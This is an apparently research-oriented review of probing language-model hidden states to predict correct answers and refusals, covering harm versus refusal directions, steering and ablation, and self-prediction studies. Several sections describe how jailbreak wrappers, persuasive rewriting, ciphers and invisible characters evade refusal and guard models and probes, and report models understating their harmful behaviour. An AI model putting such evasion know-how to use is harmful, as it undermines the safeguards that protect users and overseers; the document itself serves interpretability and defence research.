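For Gemma on TriviaQA, the difference of 0.034 closes 6.8% of the distance to a perfect AUROC of 1, so the AUROC was about 0.50 with the other model's states and 0.53 with Gemma's own. Across the nine combinations for the three smaller models, the same calculation gives an AUROC of roughly 0.50 to 0.57 for the target's own states, or about 0.53 to 0.59 at the best layer. The advantage of using a model's own states is therefore real but tiny compared with the invented example, and when models disagree, a probe on those states is only slightly better than guessing.

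The disagreement test may also exaggerate the advantage of the target's own states over a neutral source. If another model's hidden state revealed only whether that model would succeed, a probe using it would be right on 80% of factual questions overall but wrong on every disagreement. Part of the difference on disagreements can therefore come from the probe predicting the other model's success instead of the target's, rather than from information in the target's own states. Consistent with this, the AUROC with the other model's states was slightly below 0.5 in a few cases.

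A sentence encoder doesn't answer questions, so it can't disagree with the target and has no result of its own that could skew a probe's predictions. Researchers could still test embeddings on the questions where two language models disagree. The target's published advantages on such questions are only over other language models, so they don't show how it would compare with an embedding model.

### Refusing unanswerable questions

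Kazei predicted actual refusals, but the questions were harmless ones that the model couldn't answer. The test set has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, and 488 of them concern events after the models' training data ends. Qwen3 1.7B answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and gave a wrong answer to 402. Kazei used a probe to predict whether the model had refused or made something up on the 549 questions it didn't answer correctly.

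Kazei compared each probe with four text baselines. One used word counts, and the others used features such as the question's length and the year it mentions, in some cases with its subject and expected difficulty. The probe was more accurate than the best baseline for each model, by 7.4 points for Qwen3 1.7B, 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, though the margin for Llama is within the variation between folds.

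Dates explain part of this pattern. Qwen refused only questions about events after its training data ends, and nearly all questions about such events name a year. Word counts can therefore distinguish many wrong answers from refusals by the dates in the questions. When Kazei used only the 393 questions about later events that Qwen refused or got wrong, the probe's margin rose from 7.4 to 9.6 points. As with the disagreement test, removing the easy cases made the contribution of the hidden states easier to see.

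Llama refused 97.5% of the questions about later events that it didn't answer correctly. A classifier that recognises recent dates can predict nearly all of these refusals, so hidden states can add little. On PopQA and TriviaQA, two sets of general factual questions, a probe for Llama's refusals beat the text baseline by 18 to 25 points. The small margin on Kazei's own questions therefore doesn't mean Llama's hidden states contain little information about refusal.

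The probe for Qwen seems to work largely by detecting the first word of the response. Qwen's refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". When Kazei passed the probe's direction through the step that turns hidden states into word scores, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as". The probe worked best at the last layer, where the computation of that word is almost complete. Anyone who can read this hidden state could also run the model to produce its first word with very little extra computation, so the probability of "As" would be a useful additional baseline.

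Kazei's margins don't show how the probes would compare with sentence embeddings, which capture more than words and dates. On PopQA, Kazei's probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the text baseline by 24.9 points at predicting correct answers, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3 1.7B. But when Ashuach and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with other language models on all of TriviaQA, its own states had no advantage over theirs. The models and datasets differ, but a large margin over word counts could shrink against a stronger outside representation.

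Kazei also tested whether the probes for correct answers worked on unfamiliar datasets. Llama's probe kept about 81% of its lead over always guessing the more common label, while the probes for Qwen and Gemma lost most of theirs. Of the three models, therefore, only Llama's hidden states contained a signal the probe could reuse across datasets.

### Models that predict their own behaviour

Another way to look for an own-model advantage is to train a language model to predict behaviour and test whether it predicts its own behaviour better than another model does. Researchers call this advantage privileged access. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Would this change your answer?* using edits to prompts. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the output of a short function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b",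 it made the mistake in only one of 30.

They turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by at most 15. They trained both Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 questions about Qwen's behaviour and, separately, on the same number about Llama's. On about 1,400 to 1,500 new questions about each model, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

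Karvonen and colleagues note that Li and colleagues did find privileged access with the same two models on a narrower task, predicting whether an answer would change if a hint were removed from the prompt. They suggest the effect may be fragile. It's also possible that a model predicting a broad range of behaviours needs more training data to learn how it generally behaves before any private information can help.

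Untrained models don't seem to have much of an advantage in predicting their own behaviour either. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do things like give in to pushback, misuse a tool or lie under pressure. Across nine evaluations, other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Asking a model about "capable AI agents in general" also worked as well as asking it about itself, and models understated their harmful behaviour when asked about themselves.

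*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) applies a similar test to potentially harmful requests. A model predicts whether it will refuse a request, then receives the same request in a fresh conversation. Accurate predictions alone do not establish privileged access, because another model might predict the refusals equally well. If most models refuse to give instructions for making a bomb, any of them can predict the others' refusals.

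These results are weaker evidence against an advantage for a model's own hidden states than they might seem, because a model has to put its prediction into words and may not be able to report everything its hidden states contain. Researchers train probes directly on the hidden states, so Kazei's probes could detect an upcoming refusal whether or not the model could have described it.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that turn hidden states into descriptions or lists of concepts. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript of the target model's behaviour and asked it to predict the effect of an edit, with or without one of the tools. None of the tools improved its predictions for Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3 8B, and the conclusion was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

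The tools did improve some individual predictions. In one case, a tool's output correctly suggested that Gemma's mistaken explanation of some code came from a memorised association and not from the surrounding text. But other outputs misled the predictor, and most described the relevant concepts without connecting them. Descriptions from the tool that writes in ordinary language contained an explicit causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Such descriptions can lose information, so a probe trained on the outcomes might have found something the tools missed. The predictor also had the target's response, not only the prompt, which left less for hidden states to add.

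### From factual questions to harmful requests

Agreement between models is almost certainly a problem for harmful requests too. If a test set mixes ordinary questions with blunt requests for dangerous instructions, models trained to refuse such requests will mostly respond alike. Wrapped requests are more informative. The success counts against each model for Luo and colleagues' 100 wrapped requests imply that Llama and Qwen responded differently to at least 17, Llama and Mistral to at least 43, and Mistral and Qwen to at least 60.

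The size of the advantage on factual questions is much less likely to carry over to refusals. Whether an answer is correct depends on facts about the world that the model may not have learned, while whether the model refuses is determined by the model itself. Kazei argues that the late hidden states must encode whether the model will refuse, because the model computes its response from them. If so, the advantage of using a model's own states could be larger for predicting refusals than for predicting correct answers.

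The advantage of a model's own states could also be smaller, because developers train their models to refuse many of the same requests. Refusal may then be more like mathematics, where the problem itself contains most of what a probe needs. Consistent with this, Qwen's intent score predicted Llama's outcomes about as well as Llama's own score did, in reverse. But that score was trained to detect harmful intent, so it may have missed signals of how each model responds.

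The first word of a response also doesn't reliably show how the response will end. When Kazei pushed Qwen's hidden states strongly towards refusal on questions Qwen had answered wrongly, every response opened like a refusal, but only 30% ended as one, and the rest went on to give an answer. Similarly, a model may begin to comply with a harmful request and then stop, or begin with a warning and then comply. A hidden state that predicts the first word almost perfectly may therefore still poorly predict whether the full response is harmful.

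Random variation would make a disagreement test harder for refusals. Ashuach and colleagues avoided this by having the models always choose the most likely token, but deployed models often sample their words at random. Suppose two models usually respond differently to 10% of prompts, and a single sampled response from each model departs from its usual behaviour on 5% of prompts. If these departures are independent, the models will appear to disagree on 17.6% of prompts:

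$$0.10 \times 0.905 + 0.90 \times 0.095 = 0.176.$$

Here 0.095 is the chance that exactly one of the two responses is unusual, and 0.905 is the chance that both or neither are. Almost half of the apparent disagreements would come from prompts on which the models usually agree. Sampling several responses per prompt and using each model's most common outcome would remove most of these false disagreements.

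Some of the random variation between responses becomes predictable once the model starts to write. In the experiment that sampled 100 responses to a single wrapped request, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* also tested probes on the hidden states after one, three, five and ten tokens of the response. In some of the three models, these probes could predict whether the response would end in compliance or refusal. An embedding of the prompt alone can't do this. But an encoder that also received the first ten tokens might detect the start of an apology just as easily, so a fair comparison would have to give it the same partial response.

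## Which layers and token positions carry harm and refusal

A probe that reads hidden states a few tokens into a response has information that a probe on the prompt lacks. The information available to a probe also depends on the layer and on the token position within the prompt. Researchers often say that a model "stores" safety information at a certain layer or token, which can mean several things.

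The information can be in the wording of the prompt, which anyone can read, or in the target model's weights, which determine what the model does with that wording. It can also be in the hidden states, which contain the results of applying the weights to the wording and which a probe takes as input. The model computes the hidden states afresh for each prompt, so nothing carries over from an unrelated prompt.

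Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much a model's weights affect whether it refuses. They started with 75 models of 1 billion parameters, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, making 150 models. They sampled 20 responses from every model to each of about 3,200 harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, and recorded how often the model failed to refuse each request. These rates had a correlation of 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models from runs on different data.

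Squared correlations show that one model's rates can account for 97% of the variation in another's when both come from the same run, and 66% when they come from separate runs on the same data. About a third of the variation in which wrapped requests succeed therefore depends on details of the weights that the training data doesn't determine. An embedding classifier could learn some of this from the particular model's responses, but that may be hard. When Chang and colleagues removed the average effects of each wrapper and each request, leaving only how a model reacts to a particular combination of the two, the gap between the same-run and separate-run correlations grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

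A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads, so researchers also change the hidden state and see whether the response changes. They can push the state along a direction (steering) or remove its component along that direction (ablation). *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports a steering test in eight models, which refused more often when harmfully worded text was added to the end of the prompt. Steering against each model's own refusal direction at the end of the prompt undid 41 to 92% of that increase. Steering by the same amount in random directions changed the refusal rate by at most two percentage points.

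### Harm at the end of the request, refusal after it

A chat template adds a few fixed tokens after each request to mark the end of the user's turn. The last token of the request and the last template token can both attend to the whole request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares the hidden states at these two positions in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

The template tokens affect refusal even though they are the same for every request. Removing the template tokens after the request lowered the refusal rate on AdvBench from 100% to 85% for Llama 2, from 96% to 59% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% for Qwen2. Part of the computation that leads to refusal may happen at these tokens, although an unfamiliar format could also weaken refusals in other ways.

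To find out what each position encodes, the researchers averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it answered. They then scored other prompts by which average they resembled more:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}}).$$

The most informative prompts are those where harm and refusal come apart. The table shows which average these prompts resembled more at each position.

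| Prompts | Last token of the request | Last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

The states therefore group mainly by harm at the end of the request, but by the end of the template they group mainly by whether the model refuses. The prompts came from several collections, so similar wording could explain the grouping at one position, but it can't easily explain why the same prompts change groups a few tokens later.

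The study also tested whether the two signals have different effects. The researchers computed a harm direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last template token. Steering along either one made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of them with the harm direction and 100% with the refusal direction, so refusals alone can't show that the directions differ.

For a better test, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not, which made the correct answer for a harmless request resemble a refusal. Steering harmless requests along the harm direction changed the model's answer to "Certainly", while steering them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, steering against the harm direction changed the answer to "No", but steering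 against the refusal direction did not.

This is good evidence that the two directions have different effects. It is weaker evidence that the harm direction represents harm itself, because a direction for alarming topics could change the answers in the same way.

Other work also finds that the harm and refusal signals are mostly separate. The cosine similarity between their directions was about 0.1 in Llama 2, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports 0.16 for GPT-OSS, where 0 means the directions are at right angles. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) studies attacks spread over several messages. In most settings, directions from the end of the request separated the classes better than directions from the template tokens. Directions for whether an attack succeeded varied more between models and attack methods, which suggests that a single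 outcome signal is unlikely to work for all of them.

### Where the two signals disagree

The grouping holds on average, but many individual prompts don't follow it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* turns the harm score into a classifier that flags a prompt if its average score over all layers is positive. Among harmful requests that the model answered, the classifier flagged 94% for Llama 2 but only 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2. In the two newer models, more than 40% of these requests scored as harmless even at the end of the request. The classifier did better on harmless requests that the model refused, correctly classifying 79 to 100% of them as harmless.

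Attacks that used optimised strings of characters or wrapper templates generally suppressed the refusal signal but in some cases left the harm signal strong. Persuasive rewriting sometimes suppressed the harm signal as well. The classifier caught 42 to 75% of successful persuasive attacks, depending on the model, compared with 91 to 100% of successful attacks that used optimised strings. Llama Guard 3 caught at most 18% of the persuasive ones.

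A signal that tracks refusals in the original model may also stop predicting them after fine-tuning. After the researchers trained a model on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, it began to comply with new harmful requests, but its harm scores barely changed. They report a similar result for the refusal representation.

Harm and refusal are each represented in more than one layer. In Llama 3, steering with the harm direction caused the most refusals at layer 9 of 32, and steering with the refusal direction did so at layer 11. In Llama 2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers. *HARC* found the two directions furthest apart in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B and reports a similar structure in five model families. The best layer for steering may not be the best layer for reading, because steering works only if enough layers remain to process the change.

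### What an outside embedding could match

An external embedding could probably match the harm signal more easily than the refusal signal, but this is an inference because none of these studies tested external embeddings.

The template tokens are identical for every request, so the model receives no new information about the request between the two positions. The difference comes from further computation with the target model's weights. Whether a request is harmful depends largely on its meaning, which encoders learn to represent. A particular model's decision to refuse also depends on that model's weights, which the encoder does not use.

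The refusal signal may be less specific to one model than this suggests. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a single rotation maps a transformer's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba, a language model without attention, where it still controls refusal. If models share much of the signal, another language model's hidden states might predict the target's refusals fairly well. A sentence encoder that never learned to refuse may lack the signal. Comparing a classifier on embeddings with probes at both positions, all trained on outcomes, would test the inference directly.

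### Last-token probes and wrapped requests

If the last template token mainly reflects the model's decision, it is a poor place to look for harm in a successful jailbreak. *Before the Last Token* tests probes at the last prompt token of three models. The probes were trained on plain harmful and benign prompts, so they predict harmful intent, not the outcome. The table compares them with a method that tracks hidden states across the user's message.

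| Target model | Plain harmful requests caught, last token | Same requests in wrappers, last token | Benign XSTest prompts flagged, last token | Wrapped requests caught, all tokens | Benign XSTest prompts flagged, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

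Lowering the threshold would catch more wrapped requests, but the last-token probes already flag about a quarter to a third of the benign prompts. A larger probe didn't reliably help. Each probe first compresses the hidden state to 64 numbers. Increasing this to 1,024 raised the share of wrapped requests caught to 78.0% for Llama but lowered it to 55.7% for OLMo.

The compression to 64 numbers kept only 2.4 to 3.5% of the squared length of the average difference between the missed jailbreaks and benign prompts. For a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the expected share is 64/4,096, or about 1.6%. The probes therefore had almost no access to this difference, although it was present in the hidden states.

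The study located the original request inside the wrapper for 35 to 55% of the missed prompts, depending on the model. The same probe flagged all of these requests when applied to the hidden states there. This suggests that a probe can detect harm in the middle of a prompt but miss it at the end.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the probe also gives high scores to tokens in benign prompts. When each prompt was judged by its highest-scoring token, the probe flagged every wrapped request and every benign XSTest prompt. For Llama, the benign prompts' highest scores averaged 0.998, while their last-token scores averaged 0.229. The probe was trained only on last tokens, so its scores at other tokens may mean little.

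The method in the last two columns of the table uses the whole sequence instead of one high score. It compresses each token's hidden state to 64 numbers and fits two hidden Markov models, one to harmful training prompts and one to benign ones. Each describes a sequence as moving between two unobserved states that produce different typical values. The score for a sequence *z* of *T* tokens is

$$s(z) = \frac{1}{T}\left[\log p_{\text{harmful}}(z) - \log p_{\text{benign}}(z)\right],$$

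so it is positive when the harmful model fits the sequence better. The threshold came from plain training prompts only. The method caught 90 to 95% of the wrapped requests that the last-token probes had missed.

The test had no harmless requests in the same wrappers, so a method that reacted to long or unusual prompts could do just as well. The study leaves length-matched attacks to future work. Even so, a poor result from a last-token probe can reflect where and how the probe read the hidden states, so it doesn't show that the model no longer represents the harm. The last token may still be the better place to read for predicting the outcome, since the refusal signal is clearest there.

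### Requests the model can read but an encoder may not

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to work with text whose letters had been replaced according to a fixed rule, which changes how a request looks but not what it means. The model then did at least as well on transformed test questions as on plain ones, but it responded harmfully to 68% of transformed AdvBench requests, compared with 4% of plain ones. When the fine-tuning data contained no harmful examples, these rates were 40% and 2%.

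Li and colleagues trained probes on plain harmful prompts and benign counterparts, then applied them unchanged to transformed versions of other prompts. In layers 16 to 20, the probes separated harmful from benign plain prompts almost perfectly but reached an AUROC of only about 0.80 on transformed ones. In the early layers, they were near chance on transformed prompts. A probe trained on transformed prompts might do better, so the hidden states may contain more information about harm than the 0.80 reflects.

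To test whether this difference affects behaviour, Li and colleagues copied some of the model's activations for each plain request into its processing of the transformed version. The rate of harmful responses fell by 50 to 60 percentage points. The copied activations therefore influence refusal, but they also carry information about the plain request other than its harmfulness.

A standard sentence encoder has not been trained on the letter substitution, so its embedding of a transformed request would probably contain little usable information about harm. The target model's hidden states should have a clear advantage in this case, although decoding the text before embedding it would remove much of that advantage. No experiment here compares the hidden states with the embeddings.

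Applying a probe to transformed text can also produce false discoveries. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 ways of encoding prompts on two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, with probes trained on plain text. An ordinary significance test suggested that harm was readable under 17 encodings in one guard and 12 in the other. Controlling for prompt length reduced these counts to 6 and 7.

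Further controls reduced the counts to 3 and 4. One control excluded the plain version of each test prompt from the probe's training data, because the probe's score could otherwise partly reflect prompts it had been trained on. This lowered the highest AUROC from 0.985 to 0.845. One of the rejected results involved a cipher that Llama Guard's base model couldn't decode at all. That result had seemed to show that Llama Guard could decode most harmful requests in the cipher but blocked none of them.

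Prompt length could contribute to the 0.80 that Li and colleagues found, since replacing letters one for one doesn't change the number of characters. Their near-chance results in early layers make this less likely, because a probe can probably detect length there too.

Zhang and colleagues' best-supported result involves text with invisible characters between the letters. For 7–8% of harmful prompts altered this way, the probe classified the content as harmful while the guard labelled the prompt safe. They note that this doesn't show the guard could have used the information, because they didn't intervene on the hidden states.

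### More than one refusal direction

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions for different kinds of refusal in each of three models, whereas many studies treat refusal as a single direction. Some of the refusals were responses to harmful requests. Others were responses to requests that were incomplete, needed abilities the model lacks, or treated the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of 53 to 66 degrees.

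Steering along any of the 11 directions nonetheless had similar effects, making the models refuse more prompts, both harmful and benign. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as a safety warning or a reminder that the model isn't human. Ablation gave less uniform results. Removing one category's direction stopped fewer than 20% of refusals in 26 of 33 tests on a mixed set of prompts. Removing a direction built from all the categories together stopped 70 to 87%, depending on the model.

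A simple calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose each direction *r<sub>i</sub>* has length one and combines a shared core *u* with a part *v<sub>i</sub>* that is unrelated to the others:

$$r_i = c\,u + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,v_i.$$

The cosine between any two directions is then *c*², so a cosine of 0.5 means that *c* is about 0.71. Steering along any one direction moves the hidden state along the core by 0.71 times the steering distance, which is why the directions have similar effects. Removing one direction removes only *c*², or half, of the hidden state's component along the core. Averaging 11 directions mostly cancels their unrelated parts, so removing the average removes about 92% of that component.

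Joad and colleagues found a similar structure when they broke the hidden states down with sparse autoencoders. A small set of features appeared across the kinds of refusal, and many others were specific to a style or subject.

A direction learned from one kind of refusal can therefore predict another through the part they share. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to disclosures of suicidal thoughts, which aren't harmful requests. They built a direction from unrelated harmful and harmless requests and used it to predict whether the model would refuse to engage with each disclosure. Across three datasets, the AUROC was 0.73–0.90 for Phi-4-mini and 0.88–0.93 for Llama 3.1 8B. In test sets chosen to include many refusals, ablating the direction reduced explicit refusals from about 20–31% for Phi-4-mini and 19–27% for Llama to below 1% for both.

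The direction predicted these real outcomes without being trained on any disclosures. But Goel and colleagues didn't report a text baseline for this prediction, so the wording alone might also have predicted the refusals.

The shared part doesn't account for all refusals. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused about 30 to 50% of the incomplete, unsupported or humanising requests. A probe like Kazei's, trained on refusals of unanswerable questions, may therefore miss part of what determines refusals of harmful requests.

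### Forum objections

Some forum posts argue that the usual probes and directions measure the wrong thing. Most probes read the residual stream, which is the running total of what all the layers have added so far. Cappelli, who lists a pending patent on the accompanying code, argues that researchers should instead probe the output of the small network inside a layer, before the layer adds it to that total.

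In the middle of Phi-3 Mini, the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the average vectors of harmful and benign prompts was 0.063 for the residual stream and 0.392 for the small network's output. Cappelli reports two- to fourfold gains in several other models.

This measure is of little use for predicting how well a probe would work. Suppose the two averages are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, so the measure is only 0.02. If the shared first number falls from 10 to 1, the measure rises to 1, although the averages are just as far apart. A linear probe can separate the groups equally well in both cases if their spread is the same, because its constant term offsets the shared part.

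Cappelli used only eight harmful and eight benign prompts and didn't test a classifier on new ones. The published script also reads only the residual stream, so it can't reproduce the comparison. The small network's output might still be a better place to read, but this experiment doesn't show that it is.

Refusal directions may track grammar more than danger, for instance by separating commands from statements. This concern is reasonable because the probes of Wang and colleagues flagged harmless requests phrased like harmful ones. But what a direction captures depends on how researchers build it. One built from typical phrases of refusal and agreement may mostly capture the difference between those two styles. A refusal direction should also respond to the difference between commands and statements, because commands call for refusal more often.

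Even if grammar has the larger effect on one direction, a probe can detect harm along another. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* tests this on XSTest prompts matched for surface wording. A probe limited to surface features had an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance, while a probe on the part of Falcon-Mamba that controls how much each token changes the model's memory reached 0.95.
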